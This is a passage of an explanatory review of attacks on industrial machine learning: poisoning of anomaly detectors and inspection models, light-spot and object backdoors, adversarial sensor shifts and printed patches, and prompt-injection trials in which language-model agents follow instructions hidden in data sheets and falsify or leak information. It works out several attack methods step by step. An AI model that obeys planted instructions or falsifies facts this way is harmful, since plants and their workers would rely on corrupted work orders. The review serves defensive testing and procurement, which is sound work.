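LOF score ≈ average density around the record's neighbours / density around the record itself

A score near 1 means the record is surrounded by similar ones, and a high score means it is isolated. Mislabelled records from the same attack raise the density around the new record and bring its score closer to 1.

PCA finds the patterns that account for 90% of the variation in readings across the whole training set, for instance that flow rises when a certain valve opens. Adding 1% of attack records shifts those patterns only slightly, so a later attack still fits them badly. The histogram-based detector is similarly stable because the extra records add little to its counts. Each tree in the isolation forest trains on only 256 records, of which two or three would come from attacks if attack records made up 1% of the training data.

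### Clean accuracy as a guide to choosing a model

A buyer who compared these detectors on clean data would probably choose the LSTM autoencoder or LOF. PCA would rank seventh, but its score stayed at about 0.77 or higher in every condition. It also trained in 1.5 seconds, while KNN took more than four minutes.

PCA is more robust, but on clean data it missed 31% of attack records while LOF missed 14%, so a plant that can be sure its archive is clean should prefer LOF. The F1 scores give a rough estimate of how sure it needs to be. LOF scores 0.063 higher than PCA on clean data and at least 0.370 lower after 1% random injection. PCA therefore has the higher expected score if the chance of such contamination is above 0.063 / (0.063 + 0.370), or about one in seven. Few plants could estimate that chance reliably, but one in seven seems plausible for an archive that several contractors have edited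 over ten years.

Ozbek and colleagues used only one dataset, and their setup also limits how far the ranking applies elsewhere. They tuned PCA and the one-class SVM but left the other non-neural detectors at or near their default settings. They also set every alarm threshold on correctly labelled data. A factory would probably set its thresholds on data from the same archive as its training records, including any labelling mistakes, so its results could be worse.

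Other choices may have exaggerated the damage. For most detectors, the team divided the records at random, so readings taken seconds apart could appear in both the training and the test data. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can miss attacks that were in its training data, but not that it would miss new ones. The injected records also came from across the whole set of attacks, whereas an engineer who forgets to label one incident contaminates the archive with that incident alone. The LSTM autoencoder's result needs particular care because it reads sequences, and the injected records were scattered moments that do not form a realistic sequence.

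The experiment also did not test an attacker who designs bad records to defeat a particular model. PCA may do much worse against such an attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues, who gradually shifted what PCA-based detectors had learned to treat as normal.

### Attackers who plan around automatic retraining

Kravchik and his co-authors studied a more capable attacker in three papers. In February 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai reported in *Can't Boil This Frog* that an autoencoder trained on SWaT data resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. But by December, working with Biggio, they had found ways to hide most of the seven attacks they selected from the same dataset. A vendor's report that its model withstood a poisoning test is therefore weak evidence, because a better poisoning method may succeed.

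In the December paper by Kravchik and colleagues, the attacker controls one sensor and knows exactly how the detector works. The detector retrains on recent data but discards anything that set off an alarm, so the attacker has to move gradually. The simpler of their two methods starts from a normal series of readings, *y*, and moves it towards the planned attack, *a*:

new *y* = *y* + *r*(*a* − *y*) / 2

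The attacker begins with *r* = 1, which covers half the distance. If the result would cause an alarm, the attacker reduces *r* and tries again. Otherwise, the detector trains on the false readings, and the next step starts from those readings. Eventually the detector may classify the attack itself as normal.

The researchers tested this method on seven attacks, with detectors that examined sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings. It hid the attack in 25 of the 28 combinations. It needed between one and 11 rounds of false data against detectors that examined the shortest sequences, and up to 39 against those that examined the longest. A more elaborate method, which calculates how each false reading would change the trained model, hid the attack in only 20 combinations.

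Longer sequences and a lower alarm threshold each made the detector harder to poison. On SWaT, cutting the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 caused no false alarms. In a noisier plant, a threshold that low might cause them.

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) then took away some of the attacker's advantages. They designed poison for an autoencoder and used it on a different kind of neural network. In 70 tests with artificial signals, the poison never hid the attack, although it weakened the second detector's response by a similar amount. They also simulated a chemical plant whose controllers react to false readings. The controllers absorbed small and medium changes, and large ones shut the plant down at once, so it was hard even to find an attack worth hiding. An outsider who doesn't know the model or the process therefore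 has a much harder job than the SWaT results suggest, but a dishonest integrator might know both.

### Wrong labels and altered images

For inspection cameras, the evidence points to labels as the main weakness. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), by researchers at institutions including the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and VTT, Finland's technical research centre, compared changing the labels with changing the images as ways to poison a model that finds defects on steel. For each method, the researchers looked at three aims: making the model misjudge how critical a defect is, estimate its size wrongly, or miss it altogether.

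With poisoned labels, the model could significantly misjudge the size and criticality of defects when the attacker had compromised less than 12% of the training data. Poisoned images had little effect on accuracy even when they made up more than half of a class. This makes sense because a wrong label trains the model to give a wrong answer, while a slightly altered picture of a scratch that is still labeled "scratch" trains it to give roughly the right one. A model that underestimates defects could be worse for a steelmaker than one that misses some, because the inspection records would look complete. As with SWaT, the result comes from one dataset.

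In *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack Against Crack Detection Systems*, Huo, Schmies and colleagues built a backdoor into a model that detects cracks during laser welding. Their trigger was a spot of light, added to the video digitally, that could pass for a stray reflection. When they also relabelled the cracked frames as sound, they needed to alter only 2% of the training frames. The model then missed about 94% of cracked frames that contained the light, while its accuracy on clean video fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With correct labels, they got a similar result only by altering about 40% of the frames and changing the contrast so that the model relied more on the light.

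The 94% is a share of individual frames, which makes the attack look more complete than it was. In the plotted example, the poisoned model still raised an alarm, 122 frames late. At the camera's 778 frames per second, that is a delay of about 0.16 seconds, in which the laser welds less than 3 mm. The delay could matter if the alarm is meant to correct the weld as it forms, but would matter much less if any alarm sends the whole part for manual inspection.

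Physical objects can also act as triggers. The French research institute CEA-List trained a network to locate defects in a metal plate from vibrations passing through it, and poisoned the training so that an object placed on the plate would hide a defect. CEA-List's *SHM* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in more than 80% of physical trials and more than 90% of digital ones. The model behaved normally on ordinary data, so it would have passed an acceptance test on a bare plate.

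### Models that several factories train together

Some manufacturers may prefer not to share images of their products. With federated learning, each factory trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model, which the server combines with those from other factories. The server's operator never sees the images, so they cannot check the labels.

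*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) showed how a participant in training a shared model could poison it. The attack used generated images that resembled one class, such as a particular steel defect, but were labelled as another. Across three sets of industrial images, the shared model misclassified about 84% of the targeted class, while its overall accuracy fell by less than nine percentage points. Three published defences reduced the attack's success rate only to about 67% on average.

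These figures are for an attack in which eight of the 20 participants (40%) were malicious and trained only on poisoned images. That much collusion is hard to imagine among independent manufacturers, but easier to imagine if one integrator runs the software at eight sites.

### Testing for poisoning when the vendor holds the data

Most of these experiments involve retraining the model, which a buyer usually can't do with a purchased product. The vendor can, and a contract could require it to run a contamination trial:

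1. The buyer supplies a test set that the vendor has never seen.
2. The vendor copies its training data and adds known faults with the label "normal", at 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%.
3. It retrains the model at each level, several times with different random seeds.
4. Both parties compare the results with those of the clean model, for each type of fault separately.

Ozbek and colleagues have published their code, which a vendor could adapt for sensor data. The trial measures how fragile the model is, but someone still has to check the labels to find out whether the real training data are clean.

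A buyer can often detect wrong labels by checking a small random sample. If a share *q* of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong label among *n* is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the buyer needs to check about 25 labels if 12% are wrong, 150 if 2% are wrong, and 300 if 1% are wrong. An inspector could check 300 pictures of castings in about a day.

The buyer should choose which records to check, because a dishonest vendor could otherwise supply only clean ones. The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every wrong label. That is reasonable for a visible crack but not for pressure readings, which the buyer would have to compare with maintenance logs or another independent record. Checking labels would not expose a clean-label backdoor like the second one in the welding experiment.

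If the vendor refuses all access to its data, the buyer can still test the finished model. It can collect parts from its own line, confirm their defects by another method such as X-ray, and run the model on them. It can then break down the results by defect type and size, because overall accuracy can stay high even when a targeted attack has succeeded.

A tester can look for a backdoor by presenting known defects under varied conditions, such as with glare from a lamp, a strip of tape, or a tool left on the part. At the success rate CEA-List measured, a tester who happened to use the object that triggers the backdoor would need only a few tries to notice something wrong. Finding that object is difficult, because a tester who has tried a hundred harmless objects still knows very little about the next one.

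If a model keeps retraining, the buyer can keep a set of recorded faults and simulated attacks hidden from the vendor and replay it after every update to check that each one still raises an alarm. Because a patient attacker makes small changes over time, the buyer should compare the results with those of both the previous version and the version it first accepted.

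## Trials of misleading inputs on machines, cameras and robots

An attacker can mislead a model with carefully chosen inputs even if its training data were clean. Some of these attacks have worked on real equipment, though they usually work better on a computer. In one trial, a patterned patch cut a robot arm's successes from 19 to five in 20 attempts. Trials on working factory machines are rare, and the most detailed one imitated poor maintenance more than sabotage.

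### Small shifts in sensor readings

Researchers often test fault-diagnosis models on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant with known faults. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of neural network on this simulation. Each network used the latest 32 readings from 52 sensors to classify the plant as running normally or having one of 28 faults. On unaltered data, all three were correct about 90% of the time.

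One of the six attacks they tried uses the model's gradient, which indicates whether raising or lowering each reading would make the model more wrong. The attacker then moves every reading by the same small amount, *ε*, in the harmful direction:

new *x* = *x* + *ε* × sign(gradient of the model's error at *x*)

Tiny shifts in the input can change a model's score a lot because they all move the score in the same direction. Each network's input contains 32 × 52 = 1,664 numbers. If they all had equal influence on the score, coordinated shifts would move it about 41 times as far as typical random shifts of the same size, which mostly cancel out (1,664 / √1,664 ≈ 41).

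The table shows how often the three networks were still right. *ε* is given as a share of each reading's standard deviation, so if a reactor's temperature has a standard deviation of 2°C, a shift of 1.5% is only 0.03°C.

| Attack | *ε* = 1.5% | *ε* = 6% | *ε* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts | 89–90% | 54–76% | 40–50% |
| One gradient step | 55–60% | 44–51% | 30–46% |
| One gradient step, calculated on a copy of the model | 62–71% | 46–50% | 28–33% |
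| Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest effective change | 54–61% | 40–45% | 19–24% |

The attack through a copy is the most worrying for a factory. The attacker records the model's inputs and outputs, trains another network to imitate it, and uses the copy to calculate input shifts meant to mislead the original. Keeping the model's design secret is therefore a weak defence.

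A defence can also look much better than it is. Defensive distillation trains a second network on softened versions of a first network's answers, which makes the gradient harder to exploit. At *ε* = 6%, one network protected this way was 87% accurate under the one-step attack but only 41% accurate under the attack through a copy. A buyer who saw only the first result would probably have accepted the model. Training on altered data protected the same network against all six attacks but cut its accuracy on unaltered data from 90% to 77%.

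The team also released an open tool, *AADMIP* (2024), that runs these attacks and accepts a factory's own data. Its results are probably close to a worst case, because the simulated attacker can alter every reading independently. A real intruder may control only a few sensors, whose readings have to agree with the rest.

### Readings that have to agree

If an intruder falsifies the level of a tank but not the flow into it, the two readings soon contradict each other. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much such contradictions protect water distribution systems. They first tried replaying recordings of normal operation, which researchers had assumed to be a very strong attack. But when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the readings, the replay caused more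 alarms.

Researchers calculated false readings that were consistent with the readings they could not change. In one dataset, altering four of 82 sensors cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. They also ran their attacks on a real industrial testbed, fast enough to keep up with the process. Checking readings against the physics of the process therefore catches a careless attacker much more reliably than one who has watched the plant for a while. A tester who only replays old data will get too favourable a result.

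### Five changes to a factory ventilator

The most complete trial on a factory machine took place at a synthetic fibre plant in Xanthi, Greece. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025) altered one of the plant's ten ventilators in five ways. They worked with the production and maintenance departments and made each change during a scheduled eight-hour stop. Every minute, the monitoring system recorded four measures of vibration along with the motor's speed, temperature and current.

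The researchers gave these data to four neural networks that they had trained to recognise normal operation and three faults: a damaged bearing, an unbalanced impeller (the bladed wheel that moves the air) and a cracked support. They did not retrain the networks, so none of them had a category for tampering.

To compare the networks, they devised the Mean Confusion Impact Index (MCII):

MCII = (1 / *n*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ

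Here *n* is the number of changes and *C*ᵢⱼ is the share of readings taken during change *i* that the network assigned to diagnosis *j*. The index is the share of the most common diagnosis in each change, averaged over the five changes. The researchers interpret a high score as confident misdiagnosis.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary faults | MCII |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-1D | 97.8% | 67.3% |
| CNN-1D | 97.3% | 67.8% |
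| BiLSTM | 97.8% | 70.0% |
| BiLSTM with attention | 97.6% | 71.7% |

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues conclude that ResNet50-1D is the most robust, but its lead over CNN-1D is only half a percentage point, measured in a single run on one machine. The index is also hard to interpret because it counts some reasonable answers as errors. The table below gives ResNet50-1D's most common diagnosis for each change.

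| Change | Most common diagnosis | Share | How wrong was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor moved 5 mm and turned about 15° | Normal | 50.4% | Right about the ventilator, which had no fault |
| Bolt loosened at the motor's base | Cracked support | 66.9% | Close, since the support was loose |
| New bearing fitted to a worn shaft | Normal | 68.7% | Missed a real defect |
| Bolts loosened on the bearing cap | Damaged bearing | 61.2% | Close, since it pointed to the right part |
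| Magnet attached to the impeller | Unbalanced impeller | 89.3% | Correct, since the magnet unbalanced it |

The MCII measures how consistent the network's answers are and is a poor guide to whether they are wrong. The correct answer about the magnet raises the index more than any other answer. A network that spread its answers evenly over the four diagnoses would have an MCII of 25%, which looks far better, but would be useless to a technician. The worn shaft result should concern a plant most, because a technician who relied on the network would usually have left the defect unrepaired.

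As a defence, the researchers kept most of ResNet50-1D fixed and retrained only its final stage, using labelled data from the five changes. The best version, which used a random forest, reached 96.5% accuracy and an MCII of 0.14%. Other final stages had an MCII between 0.90% and 4.88%. The 0.14% and the earlier 67.3% measure different things, because the retrained model could now name each change. It was also tested only on the changes it had trained on. The result suggests that a plant can train a model to recognise known kinds of tampering, but a new kind might still fool it.

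Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues call the changes attacks, but they describe them as common operator mistakes and based them on faults in the plant's maintenance records. The trial therefore measures how ordinary disturbances affect the networks. A skilled saboteur would start with a fault to hide, such as a failing bearing, and look for a sensor position or added weight that made it look normal. The researchers did not do this for any of the five changes.

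### Hiding a defect in a metal plate

CEA-List's experiment on structural monitoring comes closer to deliberate sabotage because its researchers targeted a specific error. They wanted the poisoned model to report a defect as less than 1 mm in radius, small enough for an inspector to ignore, whenever a certain object was on the plate.

The team's early results were much weaker than the success rate of over 80% that CEA-List reported in 2026. *Deceiving Defect Detection*, the team's September 2025 workshop presentation, gives a success rate of 51.8% with a real object, compared with 85.7% to 98.2% for triggers added digitally. The real object made every defect look smaller than it was, but often not small enough to fall below the threshold.

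Much of the gap arises because a digital trigger changes only the data, while a real object also disturbs the waves travelling through the plate, which changes the signal from the defect. The attack worked when the object and the defect were both far enough from the ring of sensors, and failed when one blocked the other. The researchers concluded that an attacker who knew where to put the object could succeed often.

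### Printed patches and inspection cameras

An intruder who can alter image files can change every pixel slightly, as with the sensor readings, but one who can reach only the parts on the conveyor needs something the camera will pick up reliably. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, showed that a small printed pattern can be enough to mislead a model, even if it is easy to see. To design one, an attacker digitally pastes a pattern into many images, at various positions and angles, and adjusts its colours to increase the model's average error. Averaging over these images helps the pattern keep working when the scene changes.

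*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested a patch meant to mislead a vision system, printed on ordinary paper and placed in an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup and other household objects. The patch still worked when tilted up to about 40° away from the camera, but lost its effect when turned more than 20° in its own plane. It also failed when bright light overexposed the image, though the same change did not affect a patch added digitally.

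Better printing may not be enough to make printed patches mislead a detector. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) used a professional printer costing about $35,000. In one test, the patches lowered a detector's average confidence in five objects only from 0.96 to 0.88, and most of that drop came from one of the objects, a cup.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested a printed patch in photographs and found that the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased from 0 to 9 metres. It also tested defences that find and remove patches. One that had performed well on digital images tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. Such a defence could be more dangerous than the attack if the camera is meant to stop a robot when someone comes near.

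Industry advice sometimes overstates what these experiments found. *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a guest article for the industrial security alliance ISAGCA, states that field conditions can cut a patch's success rate by up to 64%. The figure matches one from Schack and colleagues, but theirs is the gap of about 64% between a detector's score under coloured light in a real scene (0.40) and in a digital imitation of it (0.14). The article also credits a system called MAGIC with fooling detectors "in real factory scenes", but *MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a general method for real-world scenes.

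None of these experiments used an inspection camera on a production line. Dust and motion blur there could weaken a patch, but the camera, the lights and often the position of the part are fixed, so an attacker would have to design for much less variation than in an ordinary room.

ISAGCA recommends sticking known adversarial patterns on representative parts during the supplier's acceptance test, then varying the light, camera angle, conveyor speed and position of the part. But Schack and colleagues report that their patches were specific to the detectors they were designed for. A known pattern that fails to fool the plant's camera is therefore little evidence that the camera is secure. A tester would do better to design patches for the camera's own model, or for a copy of it.

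The tester also needs to try a plain sticker of the same size, because a sticker that covers the crack may make any camera miss it, whatever the sticker's pattern.

### Patches in front of robot arms

Some newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, tested one called OpenVLA on a small physical arm. Instructed to pick up a yellow toy duck and place it in a blue bowl, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and in five of 20 with one. Twenty attempts are enough to show a large effect but not to measure it precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with the patch runs from about 11% to 47%.

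The attacker in their scenario can design a patch using a public model and does not need the factory's own. Companies often adapt public models to their own tasks, and the patch may still work on the adapted version. Wang and colleagues found that many such patches distort how the model perceives the robot itself, in some cases as if a second arm were in the picture.

Their defence uses this. Sensors in the arm's joints give its true position, from which software calculates where the arm should appear in the image. If the model seems to locate the arm somewhere else, the software masks the suspicious part of the picture. The defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked attempts, and the arm completed the task in 16 of them. It might miss a patch that disguised only the duck, and it works only if the attacker cannot falsify the joint readings.

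Any unfamiliar object in view can make these models fail, so comparing an adversarial patch only with no patch may exaggerate the effect of its design. In simulations reported in *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one model completed 95.5% of its tasks with no patch, 62.25% with a random patch and 32.5% with the most effective adversarial patch. The random patch therefore produced more than half of the drop seen with the adversarial one. Another model was much less sensitive, completing 92.25% of its tasks with the random patch.

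*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also shows why attack success rates need a baseline. On a simulated benchmark, a patch attack with no access to the target model succeeded 86.0% of the time, but the same measure gave 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. In a test on a real Franka arm, a type common in research laboratories, the arm moved to the attackers' chosen position and stopped when the patch was in view. It resumed its task when the patch was removed and stopped again when the patch was put back. Repeating the change in this way is a simple check that the patch is the cause, and a factory could do the same with a sticker and an inspection camera.

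### Digital and physical results compared

| Experiment | Digital or simulated result | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| CEA-List, 2025: defects that looked small enough to ignore | 85.7–98.2% | 51.8% |
| CEA-List, 2026: successful attacks | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| Schack and colleagues: detector's score under coloured light, with a patch | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Wang and colleagues: tasks completed with the same type of patch | 1–10%, down from 53–78% | 25%, down from 95% |

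The physical attack was weaker than the digital one in every row, although the robot's real and simulated tasks were different. The gap varies too much for a plant to estimate its real risk by subtracting a fixed amount from a digital success rate. CEA-List's gap shrank considerably in less than a year.

Which kind of test is more realistic depends on what the attacker can reach. If an intruder can alter readings or images on the plant's network, a digital test is a reasonable imitation of the attack, provided it alters data only from sensors the intruder could plausibly control. Testers can also repeat it thousands of times on recorded data without risk to the machines.

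An attack by a supplier or contractor who can touch only the parts and sensors has to work under real lighting, vibration and movement, and a physical trial is the only good way to find out whether it does. Such trials are slow, and on running equipment they have to fit around production and safety rules. The Greek researchers could not repeat theirs extensively because that would have disrupted the plant too much. A tester can therefore use digital attacks to find the model's weak points, then run physical trials of only the few attacks that someone on the factory floor could carry out.

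## Prompt-injection experiments on industrial documents and agents

An attacker may be able to mislead a language model with a few ordinary sentences, without altering pixels or sensor readings. In a November 2026 experiment on industrial paperwork, planted instructions succeeded in 65% of 3,000 trials. The best current models resist nearly all planted commands in their developers' tests, but they may be much worse at rejecting false facts, which matter more in a data sheet.

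### From a data sheet to a work order

A line of white text hidden in a supplier's data sheet for a replacement pump could reach a work order as follows:

1. The plant saves the file in its document store.
2. Software extracts the text for the model, usually including the white text, because it ignores colour.
3. A technician asks the agent to plan the pump's next service. The agent searches the store and copies the relevant passages into its prompt, along with the planted line.
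4. The model writes a work order with the wrong pressure limit.
5. A technician approves the order, or an agent with write-back sends the new limit to the controller.

A maintenance note can take the same route, and a contractor who can log in to the maintenance system can write one. The attack fails if the search misses the passage, the model ignores it, or the technician notices that the limit looks odd.

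Sometimes the agent never reads the planted text. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave an agent 20 office tasks, each expected to take three tool calls in order, and planted an instruction in one tool's reply. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, followed the instruction in 60% of trials when the text was in the first reply, 20% when it was in the second and 10% when it was in the third. Much of the drop occurred because the agent finished early. With the text in the second reply, 13 of the 20 trials ended before the agent reached it, and the agent followed the instruction in four of the other seven. A tester therefore needs to check the agent's log to confirm that it read the planted text before counting a trial as successful resistance.

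### Six industrial tasks and 3,000 trials

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested five language models on six kinds of industrial paperwork. The table shows how often prompt-injection attacks succeeded on each task, averaged over all five models.

| Task | What the model had to produce | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Product records | A standard digital record from a data sheet | 70.4% |
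| Quality control | An inspection report from an inspector's notes | 70.4% |
| Hazard classification | A hazard summary from a supplier's safety data sheet | 64.0% |
| Predictive maintenance | A work order from sensor logs and technicians' notes | 64.0% |
| Procurement | A structured summary of a vendor's quote | 62.8% |
| Customs | Tariff codes and restricted-substance flags from a shipping manifest | 59.0% |

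The choice of model affected the success rate much more than the task did. Attacks succeeded in 89.7% of trials on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, 83.8% on Mistral-7B, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on a Claude Sonnet model. Across all five models, 1,953 of the 3,000 attacks (65.1%) succeeded.

In tests by Watson and colleagues, instructions hidden at a random point in the source document succeeded 57.0% of the time, and instructions added to the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that models may give more weight to text that comes just before their output. The 57.0% figure is more relevant to attacks by a dishonest supplier, who controls the data sheet but not the prompt. To add to the prompt, an attacker would need access to the software or to something that feeds it automatically, such as an inbox.

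The attacks had five goals. The table shows the range of success rates across the six tasks and the rates for the two most resistant models.

| Attacker's goal | Range across tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override: ignore part of the original instructions and do something else | 36–58% | 30% | 0% |
| Suppress: leave out information that belongs in the document | 27–78% | About 63% | 5% |
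| Break the format: use a different structure from the required one | 61–71% | 46% | 1% |
| Leak: reveal information that should stay private | 61–71% | 40% | 2% |
| Falsify: replace a true fact with a false one | 74–97% | 100% | 45% |

The 63% is calculated from GPT-4o's overall average.

### Why false facts got through

Attacks aimed at falsification had the highest success rate on every task, reaching 97% on predictive maintenance. Attacks on Claude Sonnet succeeded in 45% of trials when the goal was falsification, compared with an average of about 2% for the other four goals.

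The researchers think false corrections succeed because they look like normal work. A command to disregard earlier instructions has no legitimate place in a data sheet, so a model can learn to treat it as suspicious. But suppliers revise pressure limits and technicians correct their own readings, so a model that refused every correction would be useless for writing work orders. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

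If it is right, making models better at spotting commands will only partly solve the problem. An attacker could leave out the command and print the wrong pressure limit in the data sheet. That would not strictly be prompt injection, and a human clerk who copied the figure would make the same mistake.

Watson and colleagues recommend checking facts against more than one source. For the pump, software could compare the limit in the work order with the original purchase specification, provided the supplier can't edit both. Format checks are much less useful here, because a wrong number in the correct field passes them. Even attacks on the format itself succeeded at least 61% of the time on every task, although the researchers credit a rule that forbade extra fields with lowering the rate.

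### How far to trust the industrial results

Language models wrote the source documents, which the researchers then reviewed and edited. Real maintenance notes contain abbreviations, spelling mistakes and contradictions, which could either help or hinder an attacker. Each task also had only five documents, so the 3,000 trials reused the same 30 documents many times.

The paper reports 3,000 trials, but its stated design would give 4,500 (5 models × 30 documents × 2 routes × 5 goals × 3 wordings for each goal). The team may have dropped one wording for each goal, which would give exactly 3,000, but the paper does not explain the difference.

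It is also unclear which Claude model did so well. The list of tested models includes Claude 4.6 Sonnet, but the results refer to Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic, which makes both, reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, so the discrepancy matters to anyone using the 10.7% figure.

The scoring may have exaggerated some of the results. The team searched each output for text that would indicate a successful attack, such as a phrase the planted instruction had told the model to insert. In one procurement trial, Claude warned that the document contained an attempt to change the price to $0.01, and said it had used the real total of $11,040. A search for the false price would count this as a successful attack. If that happened often, the 45% for falsification is too high. In another trial, Claude flagged a confidential passage as suspicious but leaked its reference number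 by repeating it in the warning.

The average of 65.1% depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the three open models are small (seven or eight billion parameters). A factory that wants to keep its documents on its own computers might still use a model of that size, and the buyer of a finished maintenance product may not know which model it uses. For both, the figures above 80% are a better warning than the average.

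### Attackers who adapt

Watson and colleagues wrote their planted instructions in advance and did not revise them when a model resisted, although a determined attacker would. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) measured the effect of such revision using a program that rewrites its own attacks.

AutoPI starts with a fixed text that comes with the benchmark. It then has a language model write an attack for each of 132 variants of 34 known techniques, which include claims of authority, disguised text and imitations of system messages. When an attack fails, a judge model gives a reason based on the record of the agent's actions, and the attacking model uses it to write a new version.

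The researchers tested AutoPI on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which agents handle messages, bank payments and travel bookings. They compared it with attackers from other groups. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies that have worked before. Another, Climbing the Hill, is trained with reinforcement learning that rewards successful attacks. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded at least once.

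| Attacker | Attempts allowed per scenario on Qwen | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 1 | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 529 | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| AutoPI, rewriting only the fixed text | 601 | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 5.2% |

A vendor that tested an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B with only the fixed text could report that the agent resisted about 90% of attacks. A better attacker would succeed in 43% to 84% of the same scenarios. The fixed text had only one attempt, which explains some of the gap. But PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, which both trained beforehand, succeeded in 31.9% and 42.6% of scenarios on their first attempt, so the quality of the attack also mattered.

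Adapting the attack helped much less against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic. The fixed text succeeded in four of 97 scenarios and AutoPI in six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The accuracy of a fixed test can therefore vary widely between models, and a buyer can't judge it without trying an adaptive attack.

Success rates also depend on whether researchers count successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, according to the company's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*. The most vulnerable model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which 8.5% of attempts succeeded. PIMiner later attacked the same model in 21 of those scenarios and succeeded in 76.2% of them, typically with a limit of about ten attempts per scenario.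 Ten independent attempts at 8.5% would give a 59% chance of at least one success, so much of the apparent gap comes from the difference in counting. PIMiner also succeeded in 61.9% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1 and 42.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are somewhat newer models.

An attacker can have a high success rate while using only a few techniques. Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many Qwen scenarios as the version of AutoPI that tried everything, but its successes used 21 of the 34 techniques, compared with 31 for AutoPI. More than 99% of those successes included a claim of authority. If a vendor trained its agent to resist only those attacks, the agent could remain open to others, such as an instruction in another language. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that evaluators report which techniques they tried as well as how often they succeeded. A factory can ask its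 vendor for the same information.

Tests of separate defences have the same problem as tests of models. Damianakis and Psounis cite earlier research on 12 defences. Attackers' success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of them, but adaptive attackers raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. In their own test, the two researchers took attacks that had worked on Qwen and replayed them against three newer defences, which let through between 2.6% and 8.3%. They did not adapt the attacks to the defences, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. The defences also cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, which many plants would find hard to accept.

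These experiments favour the attacker, because AutoPI has access to the user's request and the result of each attempt. A supplier who hides an instruction in a data sheet usually gets no such feedback, and each failed attempt risks discovery. But a supplier who can buy the same maintenance agent can practise on its own copy first.

### Current frontier models

Developers' own tests suggest that the best models have become much harder to hijack. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, using software tools and controlling a computer through its screen.

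| Model | Success rate for attackers after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The attack success rate for a single attempt on Opus 5 was 0.2%. Opus 5 was more vulnerable as a web-browsing agent, where the rate was 3.7% without additional safeguards. With safeguards that check both what the model reads and the actions it proposes, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports this result. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September system card, notes a further improvement in those models.

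Google reported in October that Gemini 4 Argon followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, calls the model's resistance "world class" but complains that Google's safety report often gives scores without clearly explaining them. Google's 0.7% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 2.0% because the tests differ.

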